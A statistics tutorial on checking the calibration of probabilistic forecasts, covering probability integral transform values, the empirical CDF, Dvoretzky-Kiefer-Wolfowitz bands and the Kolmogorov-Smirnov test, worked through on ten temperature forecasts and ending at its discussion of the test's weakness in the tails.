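# Testing whether a probabilistic forecast is calibrated: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling tests and their weakness with small samples

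## What it means for a probabilistic forecast to be calibrated

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or next year's inflation, while a point forecast gives a single number. A probabilistic forecast is calibrated if outcomes fall in each part of the forecast distributions as often as those distributions imply. Statisticians usually check this by converting each outcome to a number between 0 and 1 and testing whether the numbers look like draws from a uniform distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely. They most often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling tests, which are easy to run but can fail to detect serious miscalibration when there are only a few outcomes.

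Suppose a forecaster issues a normal distribution (a bell curve) for the noon temperature on each of ten days. The first is centred at 14 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, the second at 17 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, and so on. One temperature is very little evidence of whether the forecasts are good. A reading of 9 degrees on the first day would be surprising, since it lies 2.5 standard deviations below the centre, but the forecast did give a reading that low a probability of about 0.6 per cent. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, point out that the distribution that generated an outcome cannot be observed even afterwards, because each occasion yields only one draw from it. Judging the forecaster therefore requires pooling the ten days, even though each day had a different forecast distribution.

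Each of the ten curves is a *predictive distribution*. We can write one as a cumulative distribution function, F, where F(y) is the probability that the outcome will be y or less. On the first day, F(14) is 0.5 and F(9) is about 0.006.

### Calibration and sharpness

Weather forecasters in many countries give the chance of rain in steps of ten percentage points, so a checker can collect all the days with a forecast of 30 per cent and count whether about 30 per cent of them were wet. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces such a record from the statistician Philip Dawid. It covers 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts that one Chicago forecaster made between 1972 and 1976, and the frequencies of rain matched the stated probabilities well. Temperature forecasts are harder to group this way, because each can be a whole probability distribution and the forecaster may never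 issue the same one twice. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, take the general principle to be that nobody should be able to tell the outcomes from random draws from the predictive distributions.

A calibrated forecast is not necessarily informative. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that varied between outcomes. One forecaster knew the mean each time and forecast the exact distribution. Another ignored it and always forecast the same wider distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, much as one might forecast the temperature on a December day from past Decembers. The first forecaster's 90 per cent intervals contained 90.0 per cent of the outcomes and the second's contained 90.7 per cent,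 so both were well calibrated by this measure. But the second forecaster's intervals were less informative because they were 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the first.

The narrower forecasts are *sharper*. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before any outcome is known, whereas calibration is a relation between forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and his co-authors recommend seeking the sharpest predictive distributions that are still calibrated. Calibration comes first because anyone can make a forecast sharper by shrinking its standard deviation, and unjustified shrinkage makes the forecast miscalibrated. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling tests assess only calibration, so a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution, which is calibrated but not sharp, can pass them.

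One reason to compare forecasts with the true distribution, rather than ask which forecast served its users better, is that users may disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is less harmful. One user may act on the average and another on the risk of large swings. Diebold and colleagues show that no ranking of wrong forecasts can satisfy every user, but that every user, however they weigh errors, does at least as well with the true distribution as with any other.

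### The probability integral transform

Evaluating each forecast's cumulative distribution function F at its outcome y puts the outcomes of all ten forecasts on a common scale. The result, u = F(y), is the outcome's *probability integral transform* (PIT) value, which is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred. An outcome at the forecast's median has a PIT value of 0.5, and the 9-degree reading on the first day has a PIT value of 0.0062.

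If the forecast is right, the PIT value has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The proof takes a line. Let Y stand for the outcome before anyone knows it, and suppose that its true distribution is F, continuous and strictly increasing, so that F has an inverse F⁻¹. Then for any u between 0 and 1,

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

The first step applies the increasing function F⁻¹ to both sides of the inequality, which doesn't change whether it holds. The second step is the definition of F. A quantity that falls at or below u with probability u, for every u between 0 and 1, is uniform. The transform is useful because this result doesn't depend on the shape of F. A narrow forecast one day and a wide or lopsided one the next both produce draws from the same uniform distribution, provided each was the correct distribution for its day.

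If the PIT values are uniform, every interval between two forecast quantiles contains the outcome as often as it should. For example, an outcome lies inside the central 90 per cent interval exactly when its PIT value lies between 0.05 and 0.95, which happens 90 per cent of the time when the values are uniform. Uniformity of the PIT values is called *probabilistic calibration*. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call it the most popular notion of calibration for numerical outcomes, and "calibrated" on its own usually means this. They also describe stronger notions, and uniform PIT values are necessary but not sufficient for a sequence of forecasts to be right. Forecasts of counts, and forecasts that exist only as a set of simulations, need an adjusted version of the transform.

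### What each kind of error does to the PIT values

If the forecast is F but the outcomes follow another distribution, G, the same algebra gives P(F(Y) ≤ u) = G(F⁻¹(u)). Differentiating this gives the density of the PIT values, which Diebold and colleagues write as the true density divided by the forecast density, both at F⁻¹(u). This ratio is above 1 where outcomes are more common than forecast, so PIT values pile up there and thin out where outcomes are rarer.

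The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, state that on any one occasion the divergence between the true distribution and the forecast equals the divergence between the distribution of the PIT value and the uniform distribution. By this measure, a forecast is as far off on the 0-to-1 scale as it is in the original units.

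The most common calibration errors give the histogram of PIT values a recognisable shape. An overconfident forecaster issues distributions that are too narrow, so too many outcomes fall in the tails and the histogram is U-shaped. An underconfident forecaster issues distributions that are too wide, so too many outcomes fall near the centre and the histogram has a hump in the middle. Bias makes the histogram slope. If temperatures are consistently higher than forecast, for example, there are too many high PIT values and too few low ones.

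The size of the effect depends on the size of the error. A useful measure for errors of width is the *spread ratio*, the standard deviation of the outcomes around the forecast mean, divided by the standard deviation that the forecaster gave. A ratio of 1 is right, and anything above 1 is overconfident. When both the forecast and the true distribution are normal, a short calculation gives the share of PIT values to expect in different parts of the range:

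| Forecast | Lowest tenth (0 to 0.1) | Middle fifth (0.4 to 0.6) | Highest tenth (0.9 to 1) | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Too narrow, spread ratio 1.4 | 18% | 14% | 18% | U |
| Too wide, spread ratio 0.7 | 3% | 28% | 3% | Hump |
| Half a standard deviation too low | 4% | 18% | 22% | Rising slope |

Real data can mix the shapes. Diebold, Gunther and Tay tried a fixed standard normal forecast on 4,298 daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1979 to 1995. With so many returns, the histogram clearly showed a butterfly shape, with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end. This happened because share prices have more very small and very large daily moves than a normal distribution would produce.

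A histogram's shape only hints at what is wrong with a forecast, because different faults can produce the same shape. If the forecast distributions are centred too low on half the days and too high on the other half, the histogram for the first group slopes up and the histogram for the second slopes down. Combining the two gives a U, even if every distribution has the correct width. This may be why Gneiting and colleagues write only that a U-shaped histogram "often" goes with distributions that are too narrow.

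### Where the check comes from and who uses it

The transform is older than its use on forecasts. Gneiting and his co-authors trace it back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933, while Vovk (2021), in *Enhancement of prediction algorithms by betting*, credits a 1937 book by the French mathematician Paul Lévy, who used it in building a theory of probability. Most later papers cite Rosenblatt's three-page note from 1952, *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, which deals with several variables at once. Rosenblatt put the first variable through its own distribution function, the second through its distribution given the first, the third through its distribution given the first two, and so on, and showed that the results are uniform and independent. He also suggested running a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or a test due to Richard von Mises, on the transformed values. His aim was to test whether a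 sample came from a given distribution, and he did not mention forecasting.

In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) proposed judging forecasters by their probability integral transform (PIT) values. The main principle of his *prequential* approach is that a judge should look only at the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, regardless of whether the forecasts came from a physical model, a regression or a hunch. The same check therefore applies to a panel of experts as readily as to a computer program.

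Economists took up PIT checks after the 1998 paper by Diebold and his co-authors, who applied Rosenblatt's construction to a series of forecasts made one after another, where each forecast may use everything known up to that day. The joint density of the whole series is the product of these one-step-ahead densities, so if every forecast is right, the PIT values are independent draws from a uniform distribution. They preferred to look at histograms and at the correlations between successive PIT values, with formal tests as a supplement, because, they wrote, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov rejection generally gives no guidance about what went wrong. In 2007 Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery described checks of uniformity as a cornerstone of forecast evaluation.

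Meteorologists are among the heaviest users of calibration checks. A weather centre typically runs its numerical model about 20 to 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, and the checker records the observed value's rank among the runs, which is closely related to the PIT value. In economics, according to Wu and Griffin, central banks now routinely publish probabilistic forecasts, and Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013) used PIT values to check whether normal distributions around common forecasts of output growth and inflation are calibrated. Banks need distributions of possible losses on their portfolios, and *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) outlines a way to check them with the same transform, which it calls the Lévy-Rosenblatt transform. Epidemiologists adopted these checks later. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic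 forecasts*, applied the Anderson-Darling test to the PIT values of weekly Ebola forecasts for part of Sierra Leone.

These fields work with very different amounts of data. A weather service collects thousands of forecasts and outcomes in a few years. An epidemic, however, may last only a few months, and a forecaster of annual inflation gets one outcome a year.

### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the data might contradict. In a calibration test, the null hypothesis is that the PIT values are independent draws from the uniform distribution. The tester computes a *test statistic*, a number that tends to be larger the worse the data fit the null hypothesis. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value means that the data would be surprising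 if the forecaster were calibrated, but the p-value is not the probability that the forecaster is calibrated.

Before looking at the data, the tester picks a *significance level*, usually 5 per cent, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. Equivalently, the tester rejects if the test statistic reaches a *critical value*. The significance level is the rate of false alarms, so at 5 per cent, one calibrated forecaster in twenty fails the test by chance. The *power* of the test is the probability that it rejects a miscalibrated forecast. Power depends on what is wrong with the forecast, how wrong it is, and how many outcomes there are.

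A crude test of calibration counts how many of the ten days' temperatures fall outside their central 90 per cent intervals. A calibrated forecaster expects one such miss. If the days are independent, three or more misses happen 7 per cent of the time and four or more only 1.3 per cent of the time. To keep false alarms under 5 per cent, the tester can reject calibration only when there are at least four misses, so the critical value is three. For an overconfident forecaster with a spread ratio of 1.4, each outcome has a 24 per cent chance of missing its interval instead of 10 per cent, but the chance of four or more misses in ten is still only 20 per cent. That 20 per cent is the test's power against this error, which means the test fails to detect the overconfidence four times out of five.

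Such calculations depend on two conditions. One is independence, which means that knowing one PIT value doesn't help you predict the next. PIT values from one-day-ahead forecasts should be independent if the forecasts are right. Two-day-ahead forecasts overlap, so one unexpected cold front can spoil two of them, and their PIT values may be correlated even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Independence can also fail because the forecaster has overlooked something. Diebold, Gunther and Tay simulated a market that alternated between calm and turbulent spells and issued the same forecast distribution every day, estimated from the first half of the series. Over 4,000 days the PIT histogram was almost perfectly flat, but the distances of the PIT values from their average were strongly correlated from day to day, because the forecast was too wide in calm spells and too narrow in turbulent ones.

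The other condition is that the tester fixes the number of outcomes in advance. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, in *Sequentially Valid Tests for Forecast Calibration*, describe a forecaster who plans to test a year of daily forecasts but sees a strong bias after six months and tests then. The ordinary p-value is no longer valid, because the decision to stop depended on the data.

A test can reject calibration but can never prove it. A large p-value may mean that the forecasts are calibrated, that they are miscalibrated in a way this test has little power to detect, or that there were too few outcomes for any test to detect the miscalibration. Funk and colleagues note that the p-values in their own Ebola results measure how well one can reject good calibration and do not guarantee it. In the interval count above, a forecaster who is wrong by 40 per cent still passes 80 per cent of the time.

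### Ten outcomes

Back to the ten days, now with numbers. Express each miss in units of that day's forecast standard deviation, so that an outcome of 9 degrees against a forecast of 14 give or take 2 becomes −2.5. In these units every forecast is a standard normal distribution. Suppose the ten errors, from lowest to highest, and their PIT values are these:

| Error | PIT value |
|---|---|
| −2.5 | 0.0062 |
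| −1.5 | 0.0668 |
| −1.0 | 0.1587 |
| −0.6 | 0.2743 |
| −0.2 | 0.4207 |
| 0.2 | 0.5793 |
| 0.6 | 0.7257 |
| 1.0 | 0.8413 |
| 1.5 | 0.9332 |
| 2.5 | 0.9938 |

These errors are artificial, and each one on the cold side is matched by an equal one on the warm side, so the average error is exactly zero and there is no sign of bias. The problem is the width of the forecasts. If the forecasts were right, the squared errors would average about 1. Here they average 1.98, which has a square root of 1.41, so the outcomes are about 1.4 times as spread out as forecast. Two of the ten lie 2.5 standard deviations from the centre. If the normal forecasts were correct, only about one outcome in eighty would be at least that far out.

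The crude interval test does not reject calibration. Only the two extreme errors fall outside their 90 per cent intervals, and a calibrated forecaster has two or more misses in ten about 26 per cent of the time. A histogram is not much help either. If the range from 0 to 1 is split into fifths, the bins contain 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3 PIT values, against an expected 2 in each. This could be read as a U shape, but ten draws from a uniform distribution give counts at least this uneven more than 80 per cent of the time.

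Both checks lose information, because the interval count treats an error of 2.5 the same as one of 1.7, and the histogram ignores where in its bin a PIT value falls. For small samples, Gneiting and colleagues suggest plotting the cumulative share of the PIT values against the uniform distribution, which keeps every exact value. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling tests both start from that curve, and whether either test rejects these ten forecasts depends on how it measures the gap between the curve and the uniform distribution.

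## The empirical CDF and how much it varies by chance

The *empirical cumulative distribution function*, or empirical CDF, gives the share of the observed PIT values that are at or below each point u between 0 and 1:

F_n(u) = (number of PIT values at or below u) / n,

where n is the number of outcomes. For a calibrated forecaster, F_n(u) should be close to u everywhere. On a plot, the uniform distribution is the straight diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a calibrated forecaster's empirical CDF wanders around it. To judge whether a curve has strayed too far, a tester first needs to know how far chance alone would take it.

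With ten outcomes the curve is a staircase of ten steps, each 0.1 high. For the ten temperature forecasts it stays at 0 until u = 0.0062, where it jumps to 0.1. It reaches 0.2 at 0.0668 and 0.3 at 0.1587, and it takes another step at each PIT value until it reaches 1 at 0.9938. The steps are close together near the two ends and farther apart in the middle, so the staircase is mostly above the diagonal in the lower half and mostly below it in the upper half. At 0.1587 it is 0.14 above the diagonal, and just before 0.8413 it is 0.14 below. An overconfident forecaster's U-shaped histogram has this shape in cumulative form.

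Unlike a histogram, the empirical CDF doesn't depend on a choice of bins. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, plot histograms of one sample of 250 values. With 20 bins, every bar stays within its 95 per cent limits, but with 50 bins at least one bar falls outside them.

### Variation at a single point

If the forecaster is calibrated, each PIT value has probability u of being at or below a given point u, such as 0.3. The number of values at or below u, n·F_n(u), therefore has a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability u, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

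The mean and variance follow in a few steps. Score each outcome 1 if its PIT value is at or below u and 0 otherwise. The score has mean u, and its variance is u − u², or u(1−u). The variances of independent scores add up, so the count has variance n·u(1−u). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n², which gives

mean of F_n(u) = u, variance of F_n(u) = u(1−u)/n.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance:

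| Point u | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.137 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.050 | 0.016 |

When the forecast is calibrated, the empirical CDF varies most by chance at u = 0.5, because an outcome is as likely to fall below the forecast median as above it, so each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At u = 0.01 nearly every score is 0, so the empirical CDF varies little. At u = 0 and u = 1 it doesn't vary at all, since every PIT value lies between 0 and 1.

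Relative to u, however, the variation is largest in the tails. With ten outcomes, the standard deviation of F_n at the median is about a third of its expected value. At the 5th percentile the standard deviation is 0.069, which is larger than the expected value of 0.05.

The same table works for temperature and inflation forecasts because a calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniform in both cases. Dudley (2011) notes in *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant* that the largest gap between the empirical and true curves has the same distribution for every continuous F.

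### How coarse ten outcomes are

The standard deviation understates the difficulty in small samples, because F_n can take only a few values. With ten outcomes it can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so it can never equal 0.05 at the 5th percentile, even if the forecaster is perfect. A calibrated forecaster has a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 10) of no outcomes below the 5th percentile, a 32 per cent chance of one, and a 9 per cent chance of two or more. The most likely result is therefore an empty tail, but a forecaster whose distributions are somewhat too narrow or far too wide could easily produce one too.

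A calibrated forecaster needs 59 outcomes to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one falling below the 5th percentile of its forecast, and 299 to have the same chance of one falling below the 1st percentile. Fewer outcomes are needed to get some in the middle of the range, but the counts there also vary by chance. With ten outcomes, a calibrated forecaster will have eight or more on the same side of the forecast medians about 11 per cent of the time.

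### Neighbouring points and the Brownian bridge

The values of F_n at different points aren't independent. If three of the ten PIT values happen to land below 0.1, the curve is 0.2 too high there, and it will probably still be too high at 0.15, since the same three outcomes count towards both points. For two points u and v, the covariance is

covariance of F_n(u) and F_n(v) = [min(u, v) − uv] / n.

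The product of an outcome's scores at u and v is 1 only if the PIT value is at or below the smaller of the two points, so the product's average is min(u, v). Subtracting uv, the product of the two means, gives the covariance for one outcome, and averaging over n outcomes divides it by n. When u = v, the formula reduces to the variance.

At any sample size, the correlation between F_n(0.4) and F_n(0.5) is 0.82, and the correlation between F_n(0.1) and F_n(0.9) is 0.11. A long stretch of curve above the diagonal is much weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks, because a few low outcomes near its start can raise the whole stretch.

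With many outcomes the steps become too small to see, and the gap between the empirical CDF and the diagonal looks like a jagged random path called a *Brownian bridge*. This is the path of a particle that moves up or down at random at every instant, restricted to paths that end at the height where they began. The gap is zero at both ends, because the empirical CDF must meet the diagonal at 0 and 1, and it varies most around the halfway point.

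By Donsker's theorem, as n grows, the distribution of the curve √n·(F_n(u) − u) approaches that of a Brownian bridge, which has variance u(1−u) at each point and covariance min(u, v) − uv between points. Lis (2026), in *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform*, illustrates the theorem by drawing 1,000 uniform samples, sorting each one, and measuring how much the value at each rank varies between samples. The variation shrinks as the samples get larger, but when multiplied by √n it approaches a single profile, lowest at the ends and highest in the centre.

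The Brownian bridge is a large-sample approximation, and the guarantees on how quickly it becomes accurate are weak. Dudley works through one explicit bound on the distance between the two curves, which improves on a crude bound only from about 1,320 observations. In practice the approximation is useful with far fewer, but for ten outcomes a result that holds at every sample size is preferable.

### A band for the whole curve

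Such a result exists. In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that large gaps between the empirical and true curves become exponentially rare as n grows, although they left one constant unspecified. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that the constant can be 2 and cannot be any smaller. For a calibrated forecaster and any distance e,

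P(the largest gap between F_n(u) and u exceeds e) ≤ 2·exp(−2ne²).

Dudley explains why 2 is the best possible constant. In very large samples the probability on the left approaches

2·[exp(−2λ²) − exp(−8λ²) + exp(−18λ²) − …], where λ = e√n,

and the first term dominates when λ is large. At the 5 per cent level the second term is already 64,000 times smaller than the first, so the inequality is almost an equality there.

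Dudley found that Massart's argument for one step of the proof was wrong. In 2011 neither of them had a rigorous replacement, although computed values supported the step. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, instead works along the empirical CDF from right to left. Suppose k of the PIT values lie at or below v. Each of them has probability u/v of also lying at or below a smaller point u, wherever the other values fall above v. From this Reeve builds a positive quantity that averages 1 at every point and whose expected value one step to the left always equals its current value. A standard inequality limits the chance that such a quantity ever gets large, so one calculation covers every point on the curve.

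To turn the inequality into a band, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for e:

e = √(ln 40 / 2n) ≈ 1.36/√n.

A calibrated forecaster's empirical CDF stays within this distance of the diagonal, along its whole length, at least 95 per cent of the time. The distance is 0.43 for ten outcomes and 0.14 for a hundred. One can also draw a band with this half-width around the empirical CDF to show where the true curve might be. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) does this, and cuts the band off at 0 and 1 because no probability lies outside that range.

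At n = 10 the band rules out very little. At the forecast median it runs from 0.07 to 0.93, so one outcome below the median and nine above would be acceptable. The band is also slightly wider than necessary. Its half-width is 0.43, while an exact calculation for ten outcomes gives 0.41, the critical value for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D, which is the largest gap between the empirical and forecast CDFs. The difference soon becomes negligible as n grows. For 500 outcomes the formula gives 0.0607, and Dümbgen and Wellner (2014), in *Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, report 0.0604.

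The band has to be wider than the usual range for any single point because the curve can leave it at many points. With a hundred outcomes, F_n(0.5) stays within about 0.10 of 0.5 in 95 per cent of samples, while the whole curve stays within about 0.14 of the diagonal in 95 per cent of samples. Rejecting any curve that crosses the narrower single-point limits would fail far more than 5 per cent of calibrated forecasters.

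Quadrupling the number of outcomes only halves the band, because chance errors partly cancel. Among ten outcomes, the number below the median is typically 5 give or take 1.6, and among forty it is 20 give or take 3.2. The typical error in the count doubles, so the error in the share halves, from 0.16 to 0.08. A forecaster of annual inflation has a band of ±0.43 after ten years and needs another thirty to reach ±0.21. Getting to ±0.05 takes 738 outcomes, which a daily weather forecaster collects in about two years.

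### Raw gaps or scaled gaps

The band has the same width everywhere, but the empirical CDF varies less by chance near the ends than in the middle. With ten outcomes, a forecaster could have four below the 5th percentile of their forecasts and still be inside the band at that end, because the gap there is at most 0.4 and the band allows 0.43. A calibrated forecaster would have four or more outcomes that low in about one in a thousand sets of ten.

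The designer of a test therefore has to decide whether to compare the gaps as they are or to divide each squared gap by its variance, u(1−u)/n. The ten temperature forecasts show how much depends on the answer. The lower half of the staircase gives these gaps, measured just after each step, and the upper half mirrors them:

| PIT value | F_n | Gap | Standard deviation of F_n | Gap in standard deviations |
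|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0062 | 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.025 | 3.8 |
| 0.0668 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.079 | 1.7 |
| 0.1587 | 0.3 | 0.141 | 0.116 | 1.2 |
| 0.2743 | 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.9 |
| 0.4207 | 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.156 | 0.5 |

The largest raw gap is at the third outcome, where chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. The largest scaled gap is at the first outcome, the day that was 2.5 standard deviations colder than forecast.

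Raw gaps give the tails little influence. When the squared raw gaps of a calibrated forecaster are averaged over the whole range, the middle half contributes 69 per cent of the expected total, while the lowest and highest tenths together contribute less than 6 per cent. Dividing each squared gap by the gap's variance makes every part of the range contribute to the expected total in proportion to its length. In *The efficiency of Anderson-Darling test with limited sample size*, Formenti, Spadafora and colleagues (2015) describe this as weighting each squared error by the uncertainty of the empirical CDF, and point out that with few observations even a large error can lie within that uncertainty.

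A single outcome can dominate the scaled gaps, however. When the lowest of ten PIT values is 0.0062, the gap there is 3.8 standard deviations. A gap that large would be extraordinary for a normally distributed quantity, but a calibrated forecaster has at least one PIT value that low in 6 per cent of sets of ten. A lowest value of 0.001 gives a gap of 9.9 standard deviations, and a value that low or lower occurs in 1 per cent of sets. The standard deviation is a poor guide to how surprising a gap is when the expected count is close to zero.

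Bands that are more precise in the tails are also less precise in the middle. Dümbgen and Wellner compare the equal-width band with one that Art Owen published in 1995, which measures each gap by how improbable the count is and so behaves much like a scaled band. With 500 outcomes, their critical values imply that Owen's band is about 0.075 wide on each side at the median, compared with 0.060 for the equal-width band. Below the smallest outcome, Owen's band limits the true CDF to at most 0.011, and the equal-width band to at most 0.060. Dümbgen and Wellner also propose a compromise, with a width of about 0.066 on each side at the median and a limit of about 0.022 below the smallest outcome.

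The trade-off persists however many outcomes there are. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove that, away from the extreme ends, gaps stay in proportion to the standard deviation at each point multiplied by a factor that grows like the square root of log log n, and that no such bound holds without this factor. The factor grows by only about 30 per cent between a hundred outcomes and a million, but the largest scaled gap still keeps rising as new extremes occur by chance in the tails. Jager and Wellner (2007), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests via Phi-Divergences*, warn that tests based on the largest scaled gap may therefore miss errors in the middle of the distribution.

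Averaging the squared scaled gaps instead of taking the largest avoids that growth. Anderson and Darling (1952), in *Asymptotic Theory of Certain "Goodness of Fit" Criteria Based on Stochastic Processes*, treated both options in general form, with a freely chosen weight for each point u. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap with equal weights, while the Anderson-Darling test averages the squared gaps with weight 1/[u(1−u)].

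## The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects calibration when the largest vertical gap between the empirical CDF and the diagonal is bigger than chance would plausibly produce. Andrei Kolmogorov introduced this gap, D, in a 1933 paper translated into English as *On the Empirical Determination of a Distribution Function* (1992). He showed how to calculate the distribution of D for a given number of observations and derived its large-sample form. Nikolai Smirnov later gave another proof of the large-sample result and published the probabilities in *Table for Estimating the Goodness of Fit of Empirical Distributions* (1948).

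The usual alternative at the time was the chi-square test, which sorts observations into bins and compares the counts with the expected ones. Massey (1951), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*, argued that D was probably better because it uses each observation's exact value. With 200 observations and a 5 per cent significance level, the D test has at least an even chance of rejecting a distribution whose CDF has a maximum error of 0.096. For the chi-square test, the maximum error must be 0.16 to guarantee the same chance.

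### Computing D

Sort the PIT values from lowest to highest and call them u(1), u(2), …, u(n). Then

D = the largest value, over all i from 1 to n, of i/n − u(i) and u(i) − (i−1)/n.

The formula has two terms because the empirical CDF jumps from (i−1)/n to i/n at u(i). Between jumps it is flat while the diagonal rises, so the largest gap occurs at a jump. The gap is largest just after the jump if the empirical CDF is above the diagonal, and just before the jump if it is below.

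For the ten temperature forecasts, the calculation is:

| i | u(i) | i/10 − u(i) | u(i) − (i−1)/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0062 | 0.094 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.0668 | 0.133 | −0.033 |
| 3 | 0.1587 | **0.141** | −0.041 |
| 4 | 0.2743 | 0.126 | −0.026 |
| 5 | 0.4207 | 0.079 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.5793 | 0.021 | 0.079 |
| 7 | 0.7257 | −0.026 | 0.126 |
| 8 | 0.8413 | −0.041 | **0.141** |
| 9 | 0.9332 | −0.033 | 0.133 |
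| 10 | 0.9938 | 0.006 | 0.094 |

So D is 0.141, far below the 5 per cent critical value of 0.409 for ten outcomes. The test does not reject these forecasts, even though the outcomes are 1.4 times as spread out as forecast.

D is unusually small here. *Computing the Two-Sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distribution* (Simard and L'Ecuyer, 2011) gives the average D of a calibrated forecaster as about 0.87/√n, which is 0.27 for ten outcomes. The exact p-value for the ten forecasts, calculated with a matrix formula described in the same paper, is 0.97. The errors in this example are evenly spaced and symmetric, whereas random errors with the same spread would usually be more clustered and give a larger D. But a p-value of 0.97 isn't evidence that the forecasts are the right width.

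### Why one table works for every forecast

A calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniform whatever the forecast distributions are, so the distribution of D depends only on n. Kolmogorov was considering many observations from one distribution, but the same critical values apply to ten temperatures that each have their own forecast distribution. This requires the distributions to be continuous. Facchinetti (2009) notes in *A Procedure to Find Exact Critical Values of Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* that when the distribution under test is discontinuous, the distribution of D depends on it.

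With one outcome, D is the larger of u and 1 − u, so it exceeds d if u is above d or below 1 − d. If the forecast is calibrated, this has probability 2(1 − d) for d of at least 0.5. The probability is 0.05 when d is 0.975, which is the first entry in Massey's 5 per cent column. A single outcome therefore leads to rejection at the 5 per cent level only if it lies in the lowest or highest 2.5 per cent of its forecast distribution.

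With more outcomes, D is at most d exactly when every sorted PIT value is in its own permitted range:

i/n − d ≤ u(i) ≤ (i−1)/n + d.

The probability that all n values are in range at once is hard to find because sorted values are not independent. Facchinetti's method lists every place where the staircase could leave the band around the diagonal, finds the probability that each is the first exit, and adds these probabilities. Only one place can be the first exit, so a staircase that leaves the band more than once is counted only once. For ten outcomes, this means solving 22 linear equations.

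Calculating the exact distribution of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic was slow for decades. In *Evaluating Kolmogorov's Distribution*, Marsaglia, Tsang and Wang wrote that nobody had provided an easy way to compute it in the 70 years since Kolmogorov's paper, and they published a program accurate to at least 13 digits. Simard and L'Ecuyer found in 2011 that the statistical software R still used the large-sample approximation by default for more than 100 observations. In one case with 120 observations, R returned a p-value of 0.318 when the correct value was 0.300, an error too small to matter in most uses.

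### Critical values

For large n, the probability that √n·D exceeds z approaches the series given earlier for the band around the empirical CDF. The series equals 0.05 at z = 1.358, so the approximate critical value is 1.358/√n. This value is too high for small samples. At n = 10 it is 0.429, and a test with that threshold would reject 3.4 per cent of calibrated forecasters instead of 5 per cent.

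Stephens (1972), in *EDF Statistics for Goodness-of-Fit*, gives a correction that makes long tables unnecessary. Instead of √n·D, the tester calculates

D* = D·(√n + 0.12 + 0.11/√n)

and rejects at the 5 per cent level if D* exceeds 1.358, whatever n is. The threshold is 1.224 at the 10 per cent level and 1.628 at the 1 per cent level. In Stephens's example, D is 0.27 with 25 observations, so D* is 0.27 × 5.142 = 1.388 and the test rejects. Without the correction, √n·D would be 1.35 and the test would not reject.

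For the ten temperatures D* is 0.47. Dividing 1.358 by the factor in brackets gives the critical value for D itself, which is very close to Facchinetti's exact values:

| Outcomes | 1.358/√n | Stephens's correction | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.607 | 0.565 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.409 |
| 20 | 0.304 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.188 | |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.134 | |

### Weakness in the tails

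The critical value is the same at every point of the curve, so the test rarely rejects because of the tails alone. With ten outcomes, the gap at the 5th percentile exceeds the critical value of 0.409 only if at least five outcomes fall below that percentile, which happens to a calibrated forecaster about once in 16,000 sets of ten. A test that only counted outcomes below the 5th percentile would reject if three or more fell there, which happens by chance 1.2 per cent of the time.

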